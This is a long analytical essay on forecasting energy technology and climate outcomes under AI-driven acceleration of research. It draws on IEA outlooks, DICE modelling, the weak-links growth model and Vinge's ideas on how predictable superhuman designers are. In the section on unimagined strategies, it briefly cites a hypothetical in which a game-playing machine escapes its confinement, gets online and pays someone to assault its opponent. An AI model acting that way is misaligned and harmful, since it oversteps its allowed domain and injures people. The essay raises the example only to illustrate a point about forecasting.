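A tenfold speed-up would turn the same 10% annual decline into 65%. The fastest decline among the 51 products in the later study was for hard disk drives, at about 45% a year. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen faster, by a factor of ten or more each year, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). But nobody has tested a forecasting method on dozens of ordinary technologies that suddenly began to improve at such rates.

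Past breaks also tended to affect one technology at a time. If the price of aluminium broke from its trend, the prices of beer and transistors still followed theirs, so forecasts were only slightly less accurate on average. AI acceleration could break many trends in the same few years and in the same direction. Energy outlooks are especially exposed to this because they combine forecasts for solar panels, batteries, reactors and other technologies. If all of these became cheaper faster than expected, the errors in cost would not cancel, although solar's share might change less than its price because its rivals would be improving too. The record of past breaks is therefore a good reason not to abandon trend forecasts altogether, but it is weak evidence of how accurate they would be during a general acceleration.

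### How official energy outlooks treat AI

The International Energy Agency's yearly outlook is probably the most widely used official energy outlook. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) has scenarios that run to 2050 and estimates of the resulting warming in 2100. The two scenarios that start from today's conditions differ in their assumptions about policies and how quickly people adopt new technologies. IEA's announcement of the edition, *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy, diversification and cooperation* (2025), describes three main scenarios, "none of which are forecasts".

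The IEA discusses AI acceleration in its 2025 outlook but leaves it out of the numbers. It says its analysis of AI "focuses on the near term" and lists as "known unknowns" AI's effect on economic growth, the efficiency of chips and models, how widely people will use AI, and innovation in energy technology. It thinks faster innovation may be the most substantial medium-term effect of using AI in the energy sector. It advises against counting on sudden solutions to very hard problems, but thinks small accelerations could add up to a large and uncertain effect. The agency plans to include these effects when they become apparent.

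That is defensible for a yearly publication, since the agency can revise its scenarios every autumn. It is less helpful to a company deciding now whether to build a power station that will run until 2060, because the company will have spent the money by the time the effects are apparent.

The IEA worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to model how much AI might raise productivity task by task and how the extra economic growth would affect energy use. In its 2026 report on AI, the IEA concludes that this growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. Most of the growth would come in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, which use relatively little energy. In the IEA's analysis, policies and energy technologies had a much larger effect on demand than AI-driven growth did. But AI acceleration would also change technology, so the estimate covers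 only the effect of economic growth.

Elsewhere, AI appears in these outlooks mainly as a user of electricity. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the 2026 World Energy Outlook, released in November, projects that data centres will double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The IEA lowered its outlook for their consumption somewhat because chips, power equipment and grid connections are in short supply.

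Ayman Akil of the analytics company Clarivate argues in *AI Infrastructure Is Disrupting Energy Demand Forecasts* (Energy Intelligence, 2026) that this new demand undermines the usual forecasting models. He says official projections of energy demand five to twenty years ahead have usually been accurate to within a few per cent, because demand changed slowly and for familiar reasons. Now a single company's decision can add a large block of demand before it shows up in economic statistics. Akil would stop relying on the models for one confident central forecast and use them to test what happens if technology spreads faster than the historical record suggests.

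His advice is good, but data centres' electricity use is a rather small reason to follow it. In the agency's central projection, they use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. If they used twice as much as projected, total demand would be about 3% higher, an error no larger than the ordinary ones he describes. A local grid could be in serious trouble, but the world forecast would still be roughly right. Cheaper solar panels, batteries or reactors could change it far more.

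The scenarios in the 2026 edition differ in what governments do. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at about 2.9°C if governments keep only the policies in force by August 2026, and at about 2.5°C in the scenario that also counts announced policies. Another scenario explores a stronger response to this year's energy crisis, which is centred on the Strait of Hormuz. The crisis is also the source of the "profound uncertainty" that the agency highlights, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief. Uncertainty about policy and the crisis is separate from uncertainty about the pace of research. A government could keep its policies unchanged and still see a very different energy system if clean technology became cheap enough.

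### Climate scenarios to 2100

Energy forecasts for 2100 are much rarer than shorter-range ones. Most forecasts by the International Energy Agency, the oil exporters' group OPEC and the oil company BP stop at 2050, according to The National. But climate researchers need emissions projections to the end of the century, so they have to make assumptions about the economy of 2100.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model that links economic growth, emissions and damage from warming. According to the paper, researchers had lacked a single framework for AI's various effects on the climate. In this version of DICE, AI can speed up productivity growth, automate tasks, use energy, make the economy somewhat less carbon-intensive and help people adapt to warming. The paper compares a scenario in which AI has a modest effect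 on growth, as earlier computers did, with one in which the effect is large, like that of an industrial revolution.

| | Yearly growth of income per person in 2100 | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Extra warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 61.8 | none |
| AI like earlier computers | about 2.1% | 76.2 | 0.1°C |
| AI like an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 111.1 | 0.8°C |

These results assume that climate policy stays weak, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. In the industrial-revolution case, warming reaches 4.2°C. Before subtracting the emissions AI saves, about two-thirds of the extra emissions come from computing and the rest from a larger economy.

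The model has no separate energy sector, so it can't represent AI making solar panels or fusion reactors cheap while it makes the economy grow. Ye and colleagues did estimate how much cleaner AI would have to make the economy to cancel its own emissions. In the industrial-revolution case, it would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of output by about 90%, roughly the difference between Pakistan and Sweden today. They think this is probably unrealistic, though they note that Sweden made a comparable cut in 26 years. It would be much harder for the whole world than for one rich country with plenty of hydropower. Still, if AI doubled economic growth by speeding up research, it would probably speed up energy research too.

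Even the industrial-revolution case is mild compared with the tenfold speed-up that Epoch AI describes. In that case, AI raises the model's growth rate in 2100 from 1.8% to 4.1% a year, while a tenfold increase would raise it to 18%.

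## Which steps from idea to power plant AI can shorten

The calculations so far have used a single multiplier for AI acceleration, but a new energy technology goes through many stages. People design it on computers, find materials for it, build and test a prototype, get a licence, set up factories, build the plants, connect them to the grid and persuade customers to buy the power. AI has made parts of the early stages much faster but has barely sped up most of the later ones.

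### Simulation and materials

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that holds very hot gas in place with magnets. Its designers need to know which areas of the inner wall other parts shield from the heat. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop an AI program that finds these areas faster, according to Nuclear News' *NSTX-U magnet bundle is delivered to PPPL and prepared for installation* (2026). The Princeton laboratory announced in 2025 that a calculation now takes a few milliseconds instead of about 30 minutes. That is several hundred thousand times faster, but only for one calculation about one machine's exhaust system.

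Designing a whole plant takes years. In 2023, the US Department of Energy gave eight fusion companies $46 million to design pilot plants and solve the related technical problems within five to ten years. AI programs also often need data from existing machines, and nobody has such data for a machine that hasn't been built. For example, a Princeton team trained an AI program on past experiments at a tokamak in San Diego. In live experiments, it predicted a type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gives a controller time to prevent it.

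The US government estimated in 2011 that a new material usually takes ten to twenty years to get from the laboratory to the market. AI has sped up the screening of candidate materials, and automated laboratories can make and measure some of them with little human help. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) kept changing the chemical mixture while the reactions ran, and collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods did.

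More data doesn't always lead to more discoveries. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

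Even when a discovery is real, the device built from it has to last. Engineers can age a solar cell quickly with heat and bright light, but they can't be sure it will survive 25 years on a roof until some cells have been outdoors for a long time. Nobody has yet built a neutron source that fully reproduces what the walls of a fusion power plant would endure.

### Prototypes and tests

The Princeton laboratory's own large tokamak, NSTX-U, was already under repair in April 2022. Its new central magnet, which weighs over ten tonnes and came from a manufacturer in Bilbao, did not arrive until June 2026. Faster simulations did little to help the laboratory while it waited for the magnet.

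However, some prototypes are much quicker to build. The same laboratory built MUSE, a tabletop fusion device with off-the-shelf magnets and a 3D-printed shell, in one year. AI could therefore shorten this stage indirectly by finding designs that are easier to build, though a tabletop device is a long way from a power plant.

Testing can take as long as building. JT-60SA in Japan, the world's largest operating tokamak, first produced low-power plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) in late 2023. Engineers then shut it down for about two years to install upgrades, according to OKDiario's *The world's largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning*. They are now checking it system by system before about six months of experiments, due to begin at the end of 2026. Scientists have submitted more than 150 proposals for these experiments. AI could help choose among them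 and make each day of experiments more productive, but the machine will still have been off for most of its first few years.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to avoid much of this work with a digital twin, a computer model that engineers keep matched to a real machine. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the twin would compress "years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization", according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*. When he made this prediction, the company was still building SPARC, the machine the twin is meant to copy, so it had no measurements from it to check the model against.

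### The Genesis Mission after one year

In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, the largest US programme to speed up research with AI. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its director, Darío Gil, has spoken of a future in which research goes a hundred times faster (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*).

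These two ambitions differ greatly. If productivity doubled steadily over ten years, researchers would finish in that decade what would take about 14 years at today's pace. At a hundred times today's pace, the same work would take under two months.

So far, the programme has mainly gathered money and partners. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports awards to 297 projects in the first year. The first large group of awards, made in July 2026, funds nine-month projects (UW–Madison, 2026), so most of their results are not due until 2027.

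In October, the department gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, including a digital twin for Commonwealth Fusion Systems and a system for managing underground geothermal reservoirs, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Another project aims to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes, though a factory would still have to make the chips. Gil told FedScoop that preparing data for AI still takes a huge amount of effort and that many scientific instruments need upgrades.

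### Licensing

The most often quoted estimate of what AI could do for power plants comes from about 100 experts who met at Argonne National Laboratory in December 2023. According to NS Energy, they thought AI could shorten the design and licensing of new clean energy plants by about 20%. These steps can take up to half the time needed to bring a new plant to market, so the whole process would become at most 10% shorter. A twenty-year project would finish at most two years early, and it would still take at least ten years if AI reduced design and licensing time to zero.

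The 20% forecast now looks cautious for the paperwork. Getting permission to build and run a new American reactor takes at least five years. The reactor company NuScale spent more than $500 million on one application, which took over two million hours of labour, or about a year's work for a thousand people. AI could probably do much of that writing and checking today. The regulator would still have to judge whether the reactor was safe, which may require experiments if the design is new.

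Governments can speed up licensing much more than AI has. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that at least three small reactors be running by July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy took over their approval from the usual regulator and skipped public comment and environmental reviews. Two of the reactors achieved a sustained chain reaction in June 2026, according to *Nuclear is so back. America's birthday gift to itself just went critical* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze. Neither was a commercial power station, and the first reactor's developer plans to produce electricity in 2027. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists dismissed the race as little more than publicity and warned that it discards decades of safety lessons.

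### Factories, construction and the grid

A factory for solar panels or batteries usually takes one to three years to build. AI can help engineers plan the layout and adjust the machines, but they still have to wait for the building and the equipment.

Large nuclear plants take much longer. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation. The Argonne report cites a study in which digital engineering reduced the probability of delays in nuclear construction by 21%. NS Energy's article overstates the resulting saving when it concludes that the United States could save hundreds of billions of dollars by 2050 if it builds 200 gigawatts of reactors at $6,200 per kilowatt. That much construction would cost $1.24 trillion, and 21% of it is $260 billion, but making delays 21% less likely would save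 much less than that because delays account for only part of the cost.

Even restarting an old plant can be slow. The Palisades reactor in Michigan closed in 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, planned to have it generating again by the end of 2025. Inspectors then found cracks in thousands of steam generator tubes, and Holtec moved the date to early 2026 (Dwyer, 2025, *Palisades nuclear plant restart plans pushed back to "early 2026"*). In September 2026, a fuel assembly tipped over while workers were loading the reactor. That autumn, the US energy secretary expected a restart by the end of the year (UA.News, *US energy secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). Better software might have found the cracks earlier, but people still had to repair the tubes.

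The next step is connecting the plant to the grid, for which American projects waited a median of five years in 2022. During part of that wait, engineers study how each new plant would affect the network, and AI could speed up this work. A Genesis project called GridFM 2.0 has received funding to apply AI to the grid. But if a plant needs a new high-voltage line, building it can take a decade, including the time to get landowners and local governments to agree.

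### Adoption and public consent

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

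These votes show that the need for local consent can limit AI acceleration itself, since AI systems run in data centres. They don't measure what Americans in general think, because campaigners are most likely to force a vote where opposition is strong. People raise similar objections to power lines and wind farms. AI might find a route that bothers fewer people or a design that uses less water, but residents could still refuse it.

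Skipping public comment, as the reactor programme did, saves time at first but could cause delays later if residents feel they weren't consulted. Once a technology is available and legal, customers still have to want it, and Narayanan's argument that adoption takes decades applies to this step.

### Research with nothing to build

AI can advance quickly when nobody has to build anything, as in mathematics. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A computer can check an answer almost immediately, so an AI system can try many approaches in a day, whereas a fusion researcher may have to wait months or years to find out whether an idea works.

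AI research falls between the two. Most of the work is writing software, but researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

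The October report deserves more weight because it compared the company's progress with its earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion in an interview. Both could be right if AI's contribution has only recently become large, or if AI is making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Either way, having AI write most of the code did not by itself make the research much faster.

### The weak-links model

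Suppose a power plant takes four years to design and eight to build. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even if design took no time, the plant would still take eight years to build, so the project would be only 1.5 times as fast.

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when poor performance on one limits the total, however well people or machines do the others. Their basic formula for total output is

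*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is ½, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …), which is the same arithmetic as adding up the durations of a project's stages. Whenever σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

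If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to three cases: software, which is about 2% of the American economy; all mental work that people could do remotely, which Jones and Tonetti estimate is a third; and nearly everything.

| Share of costs that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
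|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (remote mental work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Their best evidence that σ is below 1 is the history of computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so much that its share of income shrank even though people use far more of it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that people have not become 100 million times more productive along with their computers. The results in the table also depend heavily on σ, especially once machines do nearly everything.

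### What automation did after 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950. Productivity growth here means growth in output beyond what extra workers and capital explain.

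The loss is so large because machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had stayed on the same tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered, and people, who improved slowly, would have done everything else.

The 87% figure is very uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, they can show only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, which is too little to support the 87%. The summary of a February 2026 talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI*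 (2026), put automation's share of past growth at around half.

If even half of this is right, AI will help energy most by taking over work that people still do, such as inspecting welds and wiring substations, and much less by speeding up simulations that computers already run.

### The case for explosive growth

Other economists think AI could make growth keep accelerating, at least until energy or materials run short. Jones and Tonetti cite several, including Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The argument starts from the fact that people can build machines much faster than they can raise workers. Today, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If machines did every task, including research, that shortage would disappear.

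Jones and Tonetti's assumptions give a rough idea of the effect. People invest 20% of output in new capital, existing capital loses 5% of its value each year, and a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year. Capital therefore grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. In a fully automated economy, output would grow at least as fast. If better designs doubled what each dollar of capital produced, growth would rise to 11% a year, and a second doubling would raise it to 27%. A richer economy could pay for more research, so each doubling might come sooner than the last.

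Jones and Tonetti accept this reasoning. In their model, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. In their simulations, if AI automates work about as fast as American businesses have in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops working at that point.

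A rough formula in the paper implies that growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti use a historical rate of 1.7% for American business as a whole, just below that threshold, and about 4% for the computer industry. A rate just above the threshold would still mean many decades of slow acceleration, but their reassuring result depends heavily on AI resembling past automation.

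*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, disputes this assumption. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. In the version of their paper that the post discusses, the fastest scenario reached 13% by 2040, so the paper's numbers have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

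Some economists expect much less from AI than either side does. Daron Acemoglu estimates that it will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

For the next ten years, the weak-links view seems to fit energy better, because construction and testing still depend mostly on people and heavy equipment. It is much less convincing for 2060, because robots could take over the tasks that the model treats as weak links. Past automation gives little evidence of how fast that would happen. Early economic data may not settle the question either, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last few per cent.

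### How long slow stages protect a forecast

If a new kind of power plant must go through many slow stages, a forecaster can rule out its early dominance without knowing what kind it will be. The table follows a hypothetical fusion design that starts in 2026. The durations are round numbers chosen for illustration. In the second column, AI makes design and materials research ten times faster and licensing 20% shorter. In the third, robots also make construction three times faster from 2035.

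| | Today's pace | AI | AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and materials | 9 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Prototype | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Testing | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Licensing | 5 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Construction | 8 years | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| First plant opens | 2056 | 2047 | 2042 |

Infinitely fast design and materials research would bring the plant's opening forward by less than another year. With robots, licensing takes longer than construction, so changing the law could save more time than improving the robots. If regulators reduced licensing to one year, the plant would open in 2039.

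In all of these cases, the new design supplies no electricity in 2035, so it can't make a forecast for that year wrong. It could still upset a forecast for 2060. If the first plant opened in 2042, builders would have 18 years to construct more, and robots could make each one faster to build than the last.

Slow stages also delay improvements much less for technologies already in mass production. Solar panels don't need a reactor licence, and solar plants are quick to build. A manufacturer that used AI to find a better way to make silicon cells might be selling cells made that way within a few years. Much cheaper solar power in 2035 is therefore more likely than a large fusion industry.

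The finishing date of a slow stage is also hard to predict. Holtec's restart of the Palisades reactor slipped by about a year, even though the reactor was already built. Delays like this make it easier to predict the earliest year something could happen than the year it will.

Companies would have to take robots through some of the same stages, designing them, testing them on building sites and building factories to mass-produce them. Forecasters would probably see this before it changed the electricity supply, and they could shorten their assumed construction times as the robots spread. They would have less warning if robots also built the factories that make more robots.

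## Predicting what more capable designers will build

Slow testing and construction limit how soon a new kind of power plant could matter, but forecasters can't use those limits to predict what kind it will be. If AI systems become better engineers than any human, anyone forecasting the electricity supply of 2060 has to predict what designers more capable than themselves will build. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that nobody can make such predictions.

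### Vinge's claim

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge began by arguing that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out ideas in their heads. He expected machines that did this much faster still to outpace people in the same way. Developments that people had thought might take a million years would then probably happen within a century.

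If AI were a human-like mind that only ran faster, which Vinge called "weakly superhuman", forecasts would go out of date sooner but the future would still be comprehensible. Vinge also expected "strongly superhuman" minds, which would be different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and that a strongly superhuman mind might be just as far beyond ours. If so, human forecasters couldn't work out what it would design, even with centuries to think.

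He supported this with the experience of science-fiction writers, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully. When he himself tried to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. But forecasting the price of electricity, unlike writing that story, doesn't require inventing what such a character thinks and says.

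In a later email debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He said he enjoyed speculating about what would follow, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean little more than that superhumans would bring big changes. Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that even insects predict people to some extent. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and that prediction is often good enough to keep it alive.

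Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, distinguished a core claim from a strong claim in an essay for his research institute, MIRI (2007). The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future will be completely unpredictable, because only someone as intelligent as those minds could know what they would do. Anyone who extends today's trends to 2099, past the arrival of such minds, contradicts the strong claim. A forecaster can accept the core claim and still predict some things.

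### Predicting the result without the moves

The best support for the strong claim comes from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this, stating that where perfect play is impossible, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand, as one reader objected, but a forecaster who did the same with an AI engineer's calculations would be designing the power plant, much as Popper argued.

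Yampolskiy (2019) turned the argument into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof applies only to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance.

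Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they knew it would try to win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky played too poorly to tell their moves apart and would have guessed the same next move for either of them. He believed that the game would end in a win for Kasparov.

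His other example is a passenger whose local friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turn at each junction, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, and would predict the same if they had set out from a different house.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach. It requires evidence that the agent is competent. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a computer that chose chess moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. He would be equally unsure of either opponent's next move, but the computer would sometimes make dreadful moves and would play much worse than Kasparov. Yudkowsky became more confident of losing when a strong player surprised him, and a reader replied that a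 surprise from a random player makes you more confident of winning.

The effect does not depend on great intelligence either. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep it there. The prediction fails if the night is too cold for the heater to keep up.

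A simple model shows how a forecaster can become surer of a cost while becoming less sure of the design. Suppose the costs of possible power plant designs are spread evenly between a floor and ten times that floor. A designer works out the costs of *n* designs and builds the cheapest. The forecaster knows the spread of costs but can't tell the designs apart, so the chance of naming the one that gets built is 1/*n*. The chance that this design costs more than *x* times the floor is ((10 − *x*)/9)ⁿ.

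| Designs compared | Chance of naming the one chosen | 90% range for its cost, as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.05 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 to 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 to 1.03 |

Very cheap designs are probably rarer than an even spread implies, which would make it harder to get close to the floor. If the share of designs within a given distance of the floor grows with the cube of that distance, the cheapest of 1,000 designs costs between 1.3 and 2.3 times the floor. So a forecaster needs some idea of how hard the last improvements are, as well as where the floor is.

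### Strategies nobody has imagined

The table assumes that the forecaster knows the range of possible costs. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a harder case. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say exactly what it can and can't do. For a novice, a chess program is uncontainable within the game, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over.

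Uncontainability is strong when the agent knows facts that we don't, and so can use strategies we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. They could still have predicted that a sufficiently capable designer would cool the house, though not how. They might well have assumed, wrongly, that it could never get colder than the river.

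In very simple domains, greater intelligence gives no advantage. A person who knows the basic strategy can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a perfect player. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while a machine is confined to the game. It would have other strategies if it could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

A forecaster can't list unimagined strategies but can reserve some probability for them. A common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, an event given 50% scores 1, an event given 1% scores about 6.6, and an event given no chance scores infinity. Someone who divides the full 100% for the largest electricity source of 2100 among solar, wind, fission and fusion therefore risks an infinite score. Moving 5% to "something else" and cutting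 the other probabilities in proportion would avoid this. If solar had been given 60%, it would drop to 57%, and the score if solar won would rise only from 0.74 to 0.81.

### A designer who wants cheap electricity

The airport prediction works because the passenger knows that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city. The prediction also requires a usable road, since no driver can cross a river where the only bridge has collapsed. A technology forecaster likewise needs to know the designer's goal, have good reason to think the designer is competent, and know the limits of the domain.

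If companies direct very capable AI engineers to make electricity as cheap as possible, its cost will probably approach the lowest that physics and materials allow, though nobody can say how. The engineers might improve silicon panels, replace silicon, remove the metal frames or build something unlike a solar farm. A forecaster who knows the minimum cost could give a useful range without predicting which design they will choose, provided there is enough time to test and build it. However, physics sets no minimum for some costs, such as the rent on a solar farm's land, which depends on who else wants the land.

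Predicting whether solar, fission or fusion will win is harder, even if all three have excellent designers. When Deep Blue plays a novice, the winner is obvious, but when it plays a copy of itself, knowing how good it is doesn't help predict which copy will win. Suppose AI engineers bring both solar and fusion down to somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be cheaper. The forecaster knows the cheaper source's cost to within 20%, but has only a 50% chance of guessing which source it will be. Depending on the answer, solar's share of electricity could end up at 20% or 80%.

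Competition makes some things more predictable. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of several competing superintelligent agents. For example, if many companies can build nearly identical plants, competition should keep the price of electricity close to the cost of producing it.

The choice also depends on what people want besides low cost. A crowded country might pay more for a reactor because it uses less land, and a country that fears a blockade might refuse to import panels or fuel. Governments can also choose a technology by decree, as with President Trump's order for three small reactors. More capable engineers would make each of these choices cheaper to carry out, but a forecaster would still have to predict which one a government will make.

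Superhuman designers are therefore a bigger risk to DNV's forecast of solar's share than to its forecast of solar's cost. The cost forecast could also be badly wrong, but a forecaster can at least predict that competent designers will lower the cost.

### Reasoning from human-level experts

Forecasters who can't imagine what a superintelligence would design can also start with less capable AIs. Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AIs that are each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. If these could build some technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how the smarter ones would do it. Epoch AI accepts that there is some truth in the objection that predicting a superintelligence is like a beginner trying to predict a grandmaster's moves.

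The work that enough human-level experts could do is a lower bound on what AI could do, so it gives a latest date for when a technology becomes feasible. Suppose that AIs as capable as human experts exist by 2032, and that engineers can show how enough such experts, with realistic equipment, would design, test and build a working fusion power station in 15 years. Fusion power would then be feasible by 2047 at the latest. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the AIs exist by 2032 and, if they do, an 80% chance that the engineers are right, the chance that fusion power is feasible by 2047 is at least 48%. It could be higher, because smarter AIs might succeed where the engineers' plan fails.

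Economists already reason this way when they argue that AI which merely matches human abilities could push world economic growth above 30% a year.

What a billion human-level experts could build is only a lower bound on what smarter AIs could build. If the experts could not build a fusion plant by 2047, smarter AIs might. Epoch AI thinks a negative result would still be useful, because people could then argue about which extra abilities would make the difference. A forecaster needs a physical limit to show that no designer could do something.

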